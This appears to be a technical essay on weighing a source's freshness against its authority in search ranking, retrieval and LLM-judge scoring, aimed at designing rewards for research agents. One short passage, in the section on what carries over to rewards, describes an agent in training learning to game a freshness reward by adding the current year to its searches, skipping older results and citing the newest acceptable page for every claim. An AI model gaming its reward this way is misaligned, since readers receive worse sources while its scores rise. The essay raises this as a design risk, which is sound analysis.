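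The relevance model uses 95 features, one of which is the source's authority. The freshness model uses six, including the publication date, the dates mentioned in the text, the article's age relative to the other results, and how much of its content had already appeared in earlier articles. This last feature helps distinguish articles with new information from those that repeat old news. The query features include recent search volume and the ages of matching articles.

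#### What the model learned

The team kept 150,000 pairs from two months of Yahoo News searches in 2011 as training data. The queries with the highest α were mostly short names of countries and celebrities, such as "libya", "iran" and "lebron james". Those with the lowest α were more specific and longer, with the 500 most relevance-driven queries averaging 3.4 words, compared with 1.4 for the 500 most freshness-driven.

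Adding one word could move a query from one end of the list to the other. "Casey anthony trial", about a murder trial that dominated American news, was among the ten most freshness-driven queries on July 6, while "casey anthony trial summary" was among the ten most relevance-driven the day before. People who typed the shorter query probably wanted the latest development, and those who added "summary" probably wanted an overview.

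"Lake mead water level july 2011" was also in the relevance-driven group, although its answer depends on the date. The query contains the date, so a page that matches its words will tend to come from the right period. Research agents can likewise put the as-of date (the date for which the answer should hold) in their searches. That works for a measurement tied to a month, but less well for a guideline that stays in force for years after the date in its title.

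#### How much the learned balance helped

The team compared their model with three others. One was GBRank trained on grades adjusted by the fixed rule. The other two, GBRank and RankSVM, were trained on the same clicks and features as the new model but had no separate query-specific balance. Because users tend to click whatever is at the top, one test used searches for which Yahoo had randomly shuffled the first four results.

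| Model | First result clicked, shuffled searches | First result clicked, ordinary searches | Editors' grades, first result (DCG) | Editors' grades, first five results (DCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBRank, fixed demotion rule | 34.1% | 38.9% | 6.90 | 15.72 |
| RankSVM, clicks | 37.1% | 59.8% | 7.92 | 17.23 |
| GBRank, clicks | 38.8% | 59.0% | 8.17 | 17.75 |
| Learned balance, clicks | 39.7% | 61.6% | 7.22 | 18.94 |

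On the shuffled searches, the new model ranked the right result first 16% more often than the model with the fixed rule. Most of that gain probably has little to do with balancing freshness with relevance, because GBRank trained on the same clicks achieved most of it, and the model with the fixed rule had learned from grades more than two years old. The new model ranked the right result first only about 2% more often than GBRank, though its average precision over the first four results was about 6% higher. The team reported each model at the settings that worked best on the test data, which probably makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

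By the editors' grades, the new model had the best set of five results, but both of the other click-trained models ranked a better result first. The difference matters for a research agent, which often cites only one source for a claim.

Wang and colleagues traced one of the errors to a search for "afghanistan", for which the model set α at 0.77. The editors had rated the freshness of all four top results as excellent, so relevance should have decided the order. The best page led by 0.44 on relevance but trailed by 0.31 on the model's own freshness score. Weighting reduced the lead to 0.10 and the deficit to 0.24, so the model ranked this page last, despite its relevance grade of perfect, and put a page graded good first.

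### Why links favour older pages

The ranking systems described so far weigh freshness against a relevance score that already includes authority. If that authority comes from links, it has a bias towards older pages. PageRank, the link-based method on which Google built its search engine, gives a page a higher score if many other pages link to it, especially if those pages have high scores themselves. In its usual form,

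PageRank(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PageRank(*q*)/links(*q*)

where the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, links(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages, and *d* is a constant, often 0.85. The formula has no term for time. A page that has been online for seven years has had seven years to gather links, and it keeps most of them after its content goes out of date.

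Clicks also favor older pages. Dong and colleagues observe that newer pages usually have fewer clicks and external links, so recency competes with popularity. When they examined pairs of pages that their ranker had put in the wrong order, they found that in most cases it had given too much weight to clicks. *Time is of the Essence*, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues, describes the link and click information for very fresh pages as "impoverished" and uses Twitter data as additional evidence.

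A search engine can reduce the bias by recording when it found each link and giving older links less weight, so that a page's score depends more on how many people link to it now. Suppose an old page has gained 10 links a month for seven years, and a new one has gained 50 a month for three months. A plain count favours the old page by 840 to 150. If each link loses half its weight every six months, the new page leads by about 134 to 92.

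Dong and colleagues use link dates as features, including the earliest, latest and average times the search engine discovered links to a page. In one experiment, the time of the latest external link ranked 12th in importance among all features, while the first date in the page's text ranked 28th. The engine may discover a link long after someone created it, but link dates still establish a minimum age for a page. A page that already had a link three years ago must be at least three years old, whatever date it displays.

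The patent similarly measures how many standard deviations a page's current clicks are above their usual level. A page that normally gets 100 clicks a day, with a standard deviation of 20, scores 4 on a day with 180 clicks. The group found that scores above 3 suggested unusual attention. A large but steady audience does not raise a page's score.

Na Dai and Brian Davison built time into link authority itself in their 2010 paper *Freshness Matters*. PageRank scores a page by how often an imaginary surfer who follows links at random would visit it. Dai and Davison let the surfer also move between dated snapshots of the web, and made the surfer more likely to visit pages with recent activity, either on the page itself or in the links that point to it. On an archive of past web pages, their method improved on PageRank in both relevance and freshness.

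Time-aware authority works better than a recency bonus for settled findings, because a paper from 1984 can keep a high score if people still link to it. The score reflects whether others still rely on a source, which is better evidence of its current standing than its publication date. It may undervalue a classic paper if writers now link to textbooks instead.

Authority based on links responds slowly when a new document replaces an old one. When the American College of Gastroenterology published its 2024 guideline, the 2017 edition had seven years of links and the new one had almost none. Discounting old links would have narrowed the gap, but the new edition would still have needed time to gather links. Authority based on the publisher avoids this delay, because the College's standing applies to the new guideline at once. But both editions have the same publisher, so the ranking system also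 needs data showing that one replaces the other.

### What carries over to rewards

A reward for source choice can borrow the exemption for pages to which time does not matter. In both of Yahoo's schemes, freshness affects the score only after a person or a classifier has decided that freshness is relevant. A reward can also adopt the rule that a bad page never scores well just because it is new. Developers can measure freshness and quality separately, as Yin and colleagues did in their tests, even if the reward combines them for training. If a research agent's overall reward rises, they can then see whether it has found better sources or merely newer ones.

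Broad classes also avoid rewarding trivial differences in freshness. In the table, two fresh pages with the same quality grade get the same score, even if one is a day newer, so GRPO gives the model no reason to prefer either. A continuous freshness score would create small differences like the one that misled the "afghanistan" search, and GRPO can magnify these when reports are otherwise equal. However, when a stale perfect page ties with a fresh good one, the agent gets no guidance on which to choose.

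The grades are harder to transfer. Yahoo's editors graded a page for a whole query, whereas a report may cite the same page for several claims. The 2017 guideline is out of date on the recommended treatment but can still be cited for the link between *H. pylori* and ulcers. The editors also judged freshness close to the time of the search, when they could see what else was available. An LLM judge would also need to see the current alternatives, because often nothing on a page shows that it has been replaced.

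Some ranking mistakes also do less harm in a search engine than in a report. A search engine typically shows about ten results, so a user who finds an old guideline in first place may notice the new edition in third. A report usually gives one or two sources for a claim, and the reader doesn't see the pages that the agent rejected. The editors' verdict on Wang's model is an example of the difference, because a better set of five results is a success for a search engine even if the first result is worse.

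That model learned its balance from users' clicks, but research agents have no good equivalent. Readers may open a citation out of interest or suspicion, and many never open one. The balance in a reward therefore has to be set using something else, such as expert judgments or data on how often claims of a given kind change.

Finally, a ranker orders the pages it has, while an agent in training learns to seek out whatever scores well. If very fresh pages earn an extra grade, the agent can learn to add the current year to its searches, skip older results and cite the newest acceptable page for every claim. Publishers also try to exploit search rankings, but they have to guess at the rules and wait for results. The agent gets a score for every report it writes, so it can learn to exploit even a small flaw in the grading consistently.

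## How fast a claim goes out of date, and when a newer weak source is worth more

Data on how often claims change can help balance recency against authority, because age and reliability both affect how likely a source is to be right today. An older source may have been wrong from the start, or the facts may have changed since it appeared. A newer source has had less time to go out of date but may be more prone to error. Given each source's chance of being right, a short calculation gives the age at which the newer one becomes the better choice.

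### The break-even age

Suppose an older source was right with probability *a* when it appeared, and that facts of this kind change at a constant rate *r*. A fact then stays the same for a time *t* with probability exp(−*rt*), so the source is still right with probability

*a* × exp(−*rt*)

A new source that is right today with probability *b* becomes the better choice once this value falls below *b*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

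break-even age = ln(*a*/*b*) / *r*

The half-life, after which half of such claims are no longer current, is ln 2 / *r*. With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.70, the break-even age is 0.44 half-lives. That is about 13 days for a claim with a 30-day half-life and about 4.4 years for one with a 10-year half-life. The table gives the break-even age for other values of *b*, with *a* still at 0.95.

| Reliability of the newer source | 30-day half-life | 1-year half-life | 10-year half-life |
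|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.3 days | 28 days | 9 months |
| 0.80 | 7.4 days | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 0.70 | 13 days | 161 days | 4.4 years |
| 0.50 | 28 days | 338 days | 9.3 years |

The break-even age depends heavily on the reliability estimates. If the newer source is right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the break-even age falls by more than 80%. If the newer source is at least as reliable as the older source was when published, it is the better choice however old the other is.

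An agent has to choose between the sources only when they disagree. Considering only those cases doesn't change the break-even age, as long as the sources' errors are independent. If the older source is right today with probability *A* and the newer one with probability *b*, the odds in favour of the older source are *A*(1 − *b*) to *b*(1 − *A*), which are even only when *A* equals *b*. When *A* and *b* differ, the disagreement makes the choice clearer. With *A* at 0.90 and *b* at 0.70, the odds are 0.27 to 0.07, or nearly four to one.

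The formula can rank the sources correctly for both halves of the *Helicobacter* question, which no fixed bonus per year could do in the earlier example. Suppose again that the older sources have a reliability of 0.95 and the newer ones 0.70. The news item ranks above the seven-year-old guideline if treatment advice has a half-life below about 16 years. The forty-year-old paper ranks above the blog post if the causal finding has a half-life above about 91 years. Rough estimates of the half-lives are therefore enough here, although the lifetimes of medical findings vary widely.

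The rate *r* is an average across claims of one kind, so direct evidence that a particular claim has been replaced, such as the 2024 guideline, should override it.

### When the newer source has missed the change

The calculation assumes that a new source describes the world as it is now. In practice, a page can appear after a change and still give the old answer. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, studied this problem in data fusion, the field that tries to work out the truth from conflicting databases. (Xin Luna Dong, then at AT&T, is not the Dong who worked on Yahoo's rankings.) They collected listings of Manhattan restaurants from 12 websites every week from January to March 2009, and measured each site's quality in three ways:

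- **Coverage** is the share of real changes that the site records at all.
- **Exactness** is high if the site rarely makes a wrong update.
- **Freshness** is the share of its recorded changes that the site makes within a given time.

For a site that gathers its own information, multiplying exactness, coverage and freshness gives the probability that it has correctly recorded a change by a given time. All 12 sites had an exactness of at least 0.90, but their freshness, counting only changes that appeared with no measurable delay in the weekly data, ranged from 0.10 to 0.93. The New York Times had an exactness of 0.98, a coverage of 0.44 and a freshness of 0.38, so its chance of promptly recording a change was only about 0.16. For MenuPages, a specialist restaurant site, the chance was about 0.55. These figures depend on the team's reconstruction of when restaurants opened and closed, but they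 show that a careful, well-known publisher can fail to record most changes promptly.

The reliability *b* therefore depends on how recently the fact changed. A new page may be right 70% of the time in general but much less often in the week after a change, when many publishers have not yet heard of it. Those first days are also when an agent most needs the newer source to be right.

Publication dates can also understate the age of the information. Dong and colleagues give the example of a weekly newspaper that publishes news collected throughout the week, and they extend their model to allow for such delays. The same problem arises with clinical guidelines, whose authors may finish searching the literature many months before publication. The formula should measure age from the date the author last checked the claim, which is rarely given on the page.

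#### New pages that copy old ones

A copied claim is as old as the original. Suppose that restaurant listings have a 30-day half-life, and an agent finds two listings, one that its publisher checked 20 days ago and one dated today. If the older listing was 95% reliable when checked, it now has a 60% chance of being right. The agent assumes that today's listing is 70% reliable, so it prefers that one. But if today's listing is an exact copy of one from 90 days ago, it has a 12% chance of being right, even if the original was 95% reliable at the time.

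Dong and colleagues found that the site FoodBuzz added restaurants after they had closed, and inferred that it had probably copied out-of-date listings from elsewhere. Copying also creates false agreement, because five new pages that repeat one old page may look like independent confirmations but provide little more evidence than the old page alone.

To detect copying, the team compared the update histories of each pair of sites. A site that always follows another may just be slow, so they looked for coincidences that would be unlikely if the sites worked independently, such as shared mistakes or matching updates made after the true value had changed again. They then used a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, to estimate whether one site was copying the other at each point in time. They detected copying in 12 of the 66 pairs, but had only circumstantial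 evidence to support this, such as addresses that one site formatted in several styles.

The researchers could check the closures more directly. At least one site had dropped 467 of the restaurants, and telephone calls showed that 280 of these had closed. Simple voting among the sites identified 93% of the closed restaurants, and 70% of those it marked as closed really were. With the three quality measures, 83% of the restaurants marked as closed really were, and 88% of the closed restaurants were identified. Allowing for copying as well changed these figures to 86% and 87%. Most of the improvement came from measuring each site's quality, though copying could matter more on topics where many pages repeat the same press release.

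A source's reliability can also vary by subject. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), a study of conflicting stock and flight data on the web, raises the possibility that a site has precise data on one airline's flights and poor data on another's. The values of *a* and *b* therefore depend on both the source and the kind of claim. Medical Xpress, for example, reported the new *Helicobacter* regimen correctly but apparently named the wrong antibiotic in explaining the change.

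### One half-life for every document

Many retrieval systems skip these estimates and give every document the same half-life. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tests a simple version for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and passes them to a language model. Its default formula is

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

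Similarity is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the query and the document, which has a maximum of 1. The recency term starts at 1 and halves every 14 days. A document published today therefore ranks above an older one unless the older one leads on similarity by more than

(0.3 / 0.7) × (1 − 0.5^(age in days / 14))

| Age of the older document | Similarity lead that a new document can overcome |
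|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.13 |
| 14 days | 0.21 |
| 28 days | 0.32 |
| 1 year | 0.43 |
| 40 years | 0.43 |

A lead of 0.43 is very large. Grofsky tested the formula on 4,500 descriptions of software flaws from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Among records relevant to the same query, the standard deviation of similarity was between 0.06 and 0.10. The lead is therefore at least four standard deviations, so a new record's recency could outweigh almost any difference in relevance between records on the same topic.

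The formula also gives almost no recency credit to any document more than a few months old, so a new page would have the same advantage over the 2017 guideline as over the 1984 paper. Because the recency term is added to the score, a new document keeps its 0.3 even if it is irrelevant. The formula has no term for the source's reliability.

The tests measured how often the newest relevant record appeared in the top ten results. Ranking by similarity alone put it there for none of the five vulnerability queries. The default formula, with a recency weight of 0.3, did so for two, and the same formula with a weight of 0.7 did so for three. But the proportion of relevant records in the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default weight and 68% with the higher one. At a weight of 0.7, the formula ranks a brand-new document above any very old one, even if the new document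 has the lowest possible similarity score and the old one has the highest.

On a second collection, with about 850,000 computer logon events, the default formula failed on both queries. It succeeded on both after Grofsky raised the recency weight to 0.7 and cut the half-life to three days. The collection had about 12,000 events a week, so thousands were almost as new as the newest, and a 14-day half-life barely separated them. Seven queries are too few to establish the best settings, but they show that settings suited to one collection can fail on another. The tests also measure whether the formula finds the newest record, which does not always have the correct answer.

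### A separate rate for each type of fact

Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, multiply the terms instead of adding them, and let the rate of decay depend on the type of fact:

weight = source reliability × relevance × exp(−β × age)

Without the relevance term, this is the older source's current reliability in the break-even calculation, with β as the rate of change. If β is zero, age has no effect. Because the terms are multiplied, a document with a reliability of 0.2 can never have a weight above 0.2, however new it is.

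Syed and colleagues justify a separate rate for each type by considering a quantity that fluctuates around a stable average, such as the level of potassium in a patient's blood. They model it as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which random shocks push the quantity away from its average and it drifts back at a rate κ. If a measurement's usefulness means how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate of the current level, that usefulness declines as exp(−2κ × age), so β should equal 2κ. For example, if a deviation from the average typically halves in 10 days, a measurement loses half its usefulness in five. Quantities that return to their average at different rates therefore need different values of β.

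This is a good argument for measurements such as blood tests, but it doesn't apply directly to many claims in research reports. A treatment recommendation stays the same until someone replaces it, rather than fluctuating around an average, so the constant-rate calculation describes it better. Separate rates still make sense in that calculation, because some kinds of fact are replaced more often than others.

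#### What the tests found

In the first two tests, the system had to retrieve the correct answer to a query from databases of political and news events. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer in first place, 0.5 for one in second place, and so on. The third test measured what share of 897 news questions Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly from five retrieved passages.

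| Test | No time weighting | Recency alone | Decay, best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14, political events | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.608 |
| GDELT, news events | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.293 |
| News questions, share correct | 0.450 | 0.381 | 0.488 |

Ranking by recency alone did worse than ignoring time in every test and nearly halved the score on GDELT. Decay helped only at a suitable rate. On ICEWS14, a β of 10 gave the best result, while a β of 0.5 scored 0.538, below both simpler methods.

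The 0.488 on news questions is an upper limit, because the researchers gave the system the correct date for each question and it favoured passages close to that date. When the system had to work out the date from the question, it succeeded only 38% of the time, and accuracy was 0.459, or about eight more correct answers out of 897 than when it ignored time. Recency alone probably did badly because many of the questions were about a particular moment in the past. An agent answering for a past date should measure a source's age from that date, not from today.

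These results are stronger evidence for decay than for separate rates. On GDELT, the best β was 0.3 for several kinds of diplomatic action, 0.5 for assaults and fights, and 0.6 for reductions in diplomatic relations. But the overall scores in the table come from a single β for the whole database. Changing it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the score only from 0.293 to 0.292, so separate rates would probably have added little there.

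The clearest evidence for separate rates comes from a test on the hospital records of 100 patients. The best β was zero for diagnoses, 0.001 for prescriptions and vital signs, and 0.05 for laboratory results. A rate of zero for diagnoses makes sense, since chronic diseases usually persist, but the perfect score for diagnoses suggests that part of the test was easy. The result for vital signs is odd because it implies that a blood-pressure reading stays useful 50 times longer than a laboratory result, although the paper suggests a β of about 5 for vital signs. The rates that retrieve the right record in such a test may therefore not match how quickly the facts change.

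#### Judging an answer by its stalest evidence

Chronofy also scores the finished answer. It calculates the age-adjusted reliability of every fact in the model's reasoning and gives the answer the lowest value. If that score falls below a threshold, the system requests newer data. This could suit reports, where a conclusion often rests on several sources of different ages. However, the lowest value is only an upper limit on the conclusion's reliability. If a conclusion needs three independent facts, each with an 80% chance of being current, the chance that all three are current is about 51%.

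On the news questions, this score did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC for the language model's own confidence was 0.556. Syed and colleagues point out that the check still caught 24.6% of the answers that were wrong despite high confidence. But it flagged 29.4% of all answers, so it flagged these errors, the most important ones to catch, less often than it flagged answers overall. Syed and colleagues attribute the weak result to the test, which supplied only passages already known to be relevant and so left little variation in the scores.

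### Learning the rates from data

One way to estimate how fast claims go out of date is to look at how facts have changed in the past. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) does this with survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. A fact's life ends when a meaningfully different value replaces it. If a new observation repeats the old value, the fact has survived to that point.

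The method has to count facts that are still current, even though nobody knows when they will change. Suppose someone follows ten facts for five years, and two of them change after one year. Averaging only the lifetimes of those two gives one year, which is much too short for the group. Together the ten facts were current for 42 years (two for one year each and eight for five), with two changes. At a constant rate, that is 0.048 changes per fact per year and a half-life of nearly 15 years.

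Karhade applied the method to 107 Wikipedia articles, with 50 revisions sampled from each article's history. The median life was 43 days for an opening sentence, 93 days for a section summary and 3,650 days for an entry in an article's fact box. None of the category labels changed. These differences partly reflect how often editors rewrite. The method detects a new value by comparing numerical representations of the text, so it can record a fact as changed when an editor has only rephrased the opening sentence. A reward based on these figures could treat well-written, stable claims as out of date.

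#### When one rate makes things worse

A single decay rate can score an outdated fact above one that still holds. In Karhade's example, a cancer patient's record contains a genetic mutation recorded 160 days ago and blood-pressure readings from more than 100 days ago. If every fact decays on the same 90-day scale, the mutation scores 0.084 and the readings about 0.22, although the mutation is still present and the readings are useless. With learned rates, the mutation ranks second, just behind the current treatment, and the readings score zero.

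A test on simulated data found the same problem. Without time weighting, the quality of the top five results was 0.274 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a single rate for all facts reduced it to 0.015, and learned rates brought it back only to between 0.241 and 0.260, slightly below the score without time weighting. The mean reciprocal rank also fell, from 0.457 without time weighting to 0.268 at best with learned rates. Learned rates slightly increased the share of current facts in the top ten, from 24.8% to at most 26.6%. The test is much stronger evidence that a bad rate harms results than that a good one improves them.

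The result seems to conflict with Chronofy's finding that a single rate improved retrieval on GDELT, probably because lifetimes varied more in Karhade's data. The best rates for different kinds of GDELT event differed by a factor of about two, whereas Karhade's simulated facts had typical lifetimes from 20 days to about eight years. Research reports often mix claims whose lifetimes vary at least as much, so a single rate would be risky for them.

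In the simulated test, Karhade also tried adjusting the decay rates directly to improve the search results, instead of fitting them to the observed lifetimes. This reduced quality over the top ten results from 0.254 to 0.045. A training process that tunes decay rates to raise an overall score may likewise produce rates that have little to do with how facts change.

#### Whether old facts become safer

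The break-even formula assumes that a fact's risk of changing stays the same however long it has lasted. Karhade uses a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which a fact survives for a time *t* with probability

exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the time scale and κ the shape (this κ is unrelated to the one in Chronofy). The risk is constant if κ is 1, falls as the fact gets older if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. On Wikipedia, κ was between 0.17 and 0.35 for every group of facts that the method could fit. In simulated patient records, it was below 1 for nine of ten groups. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give in courses of fixed length.

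When the risk of going out of date falls as a claim ages, many claims fail early, so a newer source can overtake an unconfirmed older one sooner. With a 10-year half-life and a κ of 0.5, the break-even age for reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 is about 1.9 years, compared with 4.4 at a constant risk. But a claim that has already lasted a long time deserves more trust. With these values, a claim known to be still correct after 40 years has an 85% chance of lasting another 10, compared with 50% at a constant risk. The age of a settled finding, such as the cause of ulcers, should therefore be counted from when a good source last confirmed it, and even that age should matter little.

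The low values of κ do not prove that individual facts become less likely to change as they age. If a group contains both fast-changing and slow-changing facts, the fast-changing ones drop out first and the group's rate of change falls. In Karhade's simulation, one group of facts had a planted κ of 1.2, so their risk of changing rose with age. Fitting the whole group together gave a κ of 0.90, which implies falling risk, because the group mixed facts with different lifetimes. Fitting the three settings within the group separately gave estimates between 1.15 and 1.24.

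An agent can use the pattern even if it doesn't know how quickly a particular claim changes, because long survival is evidence that the claim changes slowly. The pattern fails for facts that change on a schedule, for which the release calendar is a better guide than any smooth curve. A monthly unemployment figure, for example, is almost certain to be the latest until the next release, when that chance drops to nearly zero.

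### Facts that become true again

All these curves fall towards zero, which assumes that a claim never becomes true again once it has become false. But a closed road can reopen, and a party can return to government. Suppose a road is open 80% of the time in the long run, and an old source that was 95% reliable says it is open. As the source ages, its chance of being right falls from 0.95 towards the long-run share of 0.80. A new source with a reliability of 0.70 therefore never overtakes it, even if the break-even formula implies that it does.

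A new page with an old answer is also harder to interpret when facts can change back to earlier values. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) considers a system that receives the value A, then B, then A again. The last A may mean that the fact has changed back, or that the system has reread an old document. The observations are identical in both cases, but the correct answer is A in the first and B in the second. No fixed rule that uses only the values and their order can get both right, and a more capable model would face the same problem.

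Yadav's experiment used 130 changes from the histories of software projects, each with an old value, a new value and a question about the current one. A memory system that replaced old values with new ones answered 98.5% of the questions correctly. When Yadav fed it the old statements again, its accuracy fell to 10.8% because it treated each one as a new change. A rule against restoring any value it had already replaced brought accuracy back to 97.7%. However, the rule would also block every genuine return to an earlier value, which the experiment did not include. Yadav added the rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases, with a small language model as the judge, so the results illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

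In a separate test on the same questions, the answering model's accuracy fell from 95.4% when it saw only the current value to 84.6% when it saw a note that the value used to be A and was now B. An agent that has correctly identified the newer source may therefore still repeat the older claim if both claims remain in its context.

Yadav proposes recording evidence of the change itself, including who made it and when it took effect. Suppose an agent finds a page from 2026 that recommends PPI triple therapy for *H. pylori*. The page could be a copy of the 2017 advice, or it could report that the College has returned to that advice. The agent can't tell which from the page's date, but a new guideline or correction from the College could settle the question. The agent would have to confirm that the College issued the document, because anyone can label a page a correction.

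## How evaluators score a page's age and authority

The break-even calculation treats a source's age and reliability as known, but an evaluator has to estimate both from a web page, usually with little more than its text, its address and any dates in its code. Several recent systems turn such estimates into scores, and their developers have published enough detail to show what affects the scores.

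### Eight criteria for a cited page

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the 3,996 web pages that 12 systems returned for 100 queries. Eight of the systems were language models with web search, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the team counted only the pages these models cited in their final answers. The other four were Google Search, from which the team took the top five results, and three search tools built for AI applications. The queries came in equal numbers from five datasets: shopping requests, multi-step factual questions, claims to verify, debatable questions and everyday questions from Quora.

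An LLM judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity concern the content. The other five are the page's freshness, author, owner, domain authority and layout.

Evaluators score a page's authority on three criteria. A page gets 5 for its author if it names an expert with verifiable credentials, and 5 for its owner if it gives an address, a phone number and the organisation's leadership or funding. Government and university sites, major news outlets and established brands get 5 for domain authority, while a small blog with no known reputation gets 3. Under the guidance, any domain ending in .gov or .edu automatically gets 5, so a student's homepage on a university site gets the same domain authority score as a medical school's treatment advice.

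Freshness has its own scale:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | Date within the last 6–12 months, current data |
| 4 | One to two years old but still valid |
| 3 | Undated "evergreen" page, or one that refers to an older context |
| 2 | Clearly obsolete, such as an old law or a discontinued product |
| 1 | More than ten years old and wrong because of its age |

This scale measures age at the top and whether the content is out of date at the bottom. No row fits a page that has a date, is more than two years old and is still correct. For example, a judge could defend giving the 1984 *Helicobacter* paper a 3 or perhaps a 2. The 2017 guideline deserves a 2, but only if the judge knows that the College has replaced it, and the judge's instructions don't include checking for a later edition.

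The criteria also overlap. A page has to cite primary sources from government, universities or science to get 5 for factual accuracy, so authority affects that score as well. A "slightly outdated" page can lose a point for relevance and more for freshness. If a reward used these criteria, a page's age would affect the total more than the stated weight on freshness suggests.

### Which date to read

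Before it can score freshness, an evaluator needs a date, and many pages have several. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, describe how they dated pages for a comparison of AI answer engines with Google. Their program looks in four places:

- meta tags, which are hidden fields in the page's code;
- structured data in a format called JSON-LD, with labelled fields such as "datePublished" and "dateModified";
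- time tags, which mark a piece of text as a date;
- dates in the visible text.

If the program finds both a publication date and an update date, it chooses the publication date. The page's age is the number of days between the chosen date and the day the program fetched the page.

Jin and colleagues use the opposite order. Their judge first checks when the page was last updated, and gives it a 5 if that was within a year of January 2026. If there is no update date, the judge uses the publication date. If there is neither, it uses clues in the text, such as a mention of a recent graphics card. The instructions specify that a page published in 2012 and updated in 2025 gets a 5, whereas Chen's rule would treat the same page as about 13 years old.

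Publication and update dates each suit some pages. The publication date misses real revisions, such as those to a government page posted in 2012 and rewritten every year since. The update date captures them, and Jin and colleagues intend freshness to mean that a person has recently checked the content. But an update date shows only that something on the page changed, or that the publisher re-dated it.

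The break-even calculation needs the date when someone last checked the claim, and neither rule finds it. Both would treat the 2025 summary in *American Family Physician* as fresher than the College's 2024 guideline, although the summary's advice comes from the guideline. An evaluator could correct this by following the summary's reference and giving the claim the guideline's date. It would have to do so for each claim, because a page can combine this year's statistics with a decades-old finding.

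### Pages without a date

Many pages have no date that a program can find. For each of two subjects, Chen and colleagues used 100 ranking queries, such as requests for the best product of a certain kind, and collected up to ten pages per query from each system.

| System | Electronics: median age | Electronics: pages with a date | Cars: median age | Cars: pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
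| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 92.5% | 148 days | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93.0% | 162 days | 73.4% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63.0% | 217 days | 42.6% |
| Google Search | 130 days | 61.5% | 493 days | 44.3% |

The answer engines cited newer pages than Google returned, especially about cars. However, the median ages cover only pages with a date, and many of Google's pages had none. If all the undated pages were older than the dated ones, the true median for Google's electronics results would be at the 81st percentile of its dated pages. For Claude, it would be at only the 54th percentile. More than half of Google's results about cars have no date, so their true median could be almost any age.

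Some types of page are probably more likely than others to lack a date. In a separate set of electronics queries, Chen and colleagues found that 34% of Google's sources were social or community pages, compared with 1% of Claude's and 8% of GPT-4o's. Claude and GPT-4o relied mostly on independent media and review sites, which usually date their articles. Part of the difference in measured age may therefore come from the types of page each system tends to cite.

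A scoring system also needs a rule for pages with no date. Jin and colleagues give an undated "evergreen" page 3 out of 5, more than they give an accurately dated but obsolete page. An undated copy of the 2017 guideline could therefore score higher than the original. Yahoo's patent instead assigns undated pages a very large default age.

Chen and colleagues also penalise missing dates, in a score they use to compare systems:

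adjusted freshness = share of pages with a date × average of 1 / (1 + age in days)

The average freshness covers only dated pages, so multiplying it by the share of pages that have dates has the same effect as giving each undated page a freshness of zero. This discourages a system from relying on undated pages, but it also treats an undated encyclopaedia entry as infinitely old.

The second factor falls steeply with age. A page published today scores 1, yesterday's page scores 0.5, and a page from 60 days ago scores 0.016, so one page from today counts as much as 61 pages from two months ago. This probably explains why GPT-4o came first on adjusted freshness for electronics, even though Claude's pages had a lower median age and almost the same share of each model's pages had dates. GPT-4o presumably cited a few more pages only days old. This curve would be useless for clinical guidelines,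 because a one-year-old page scores 0.003 and a ten-year-old page scores 0.0003.

Measurements of what answer engines cite also can't show how fast facts change. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted half-lives to the ages of the dated pages that four Chinese platforms cited, and found about 39 days for highly time-sensitive queries and 68 days for less time-sensitive ones. These numbers reflect which pages the platforms chose and which pages were available on the web. A developer who used 68 days as the decay rate for a treatment recommendation would be copying the platforms' preference for new pages, whether or not that preference was justified. The researchers work for companies in Beijing that study how brands appear in AI answers, and their queries reflect that interest.

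### How accurate the judge is

To check their LLM judge, Jin and colleagues had two graduate students score 45 pages on all eight criteria. They calculated the judge's mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its score and the students' average.

| Criterion | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.37 |
| Domain authority | 0.41 |
| Author | 0.44 |
| Layout | 0.46 |
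| Objectivity | 0.50 |
| Owner | 0.54 |
| Relevance | 0.56 |
| Freshness | 0.91 |

The paper's text puts the error within 0.5 points on every criterion, but its table shows larger errors on three of them. The error on freshness is nearly a full grade, more than twice the error on domain authority. These figures may understate the error, because the team used the same 45 pages to help choose the worked examples in the judge's prompt. However, some of the error may come from disagreement between the two students.

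The freshness scale probably causes part of the problem. Two judges can both follow the instructions and reach different scores if one looks at the date and the other checks whether the content still holds. One of the worked examples gives a page a freshness score of 2, which is supposed to mean that the page is clearly obsolete, but the only reason given is the year 2021.

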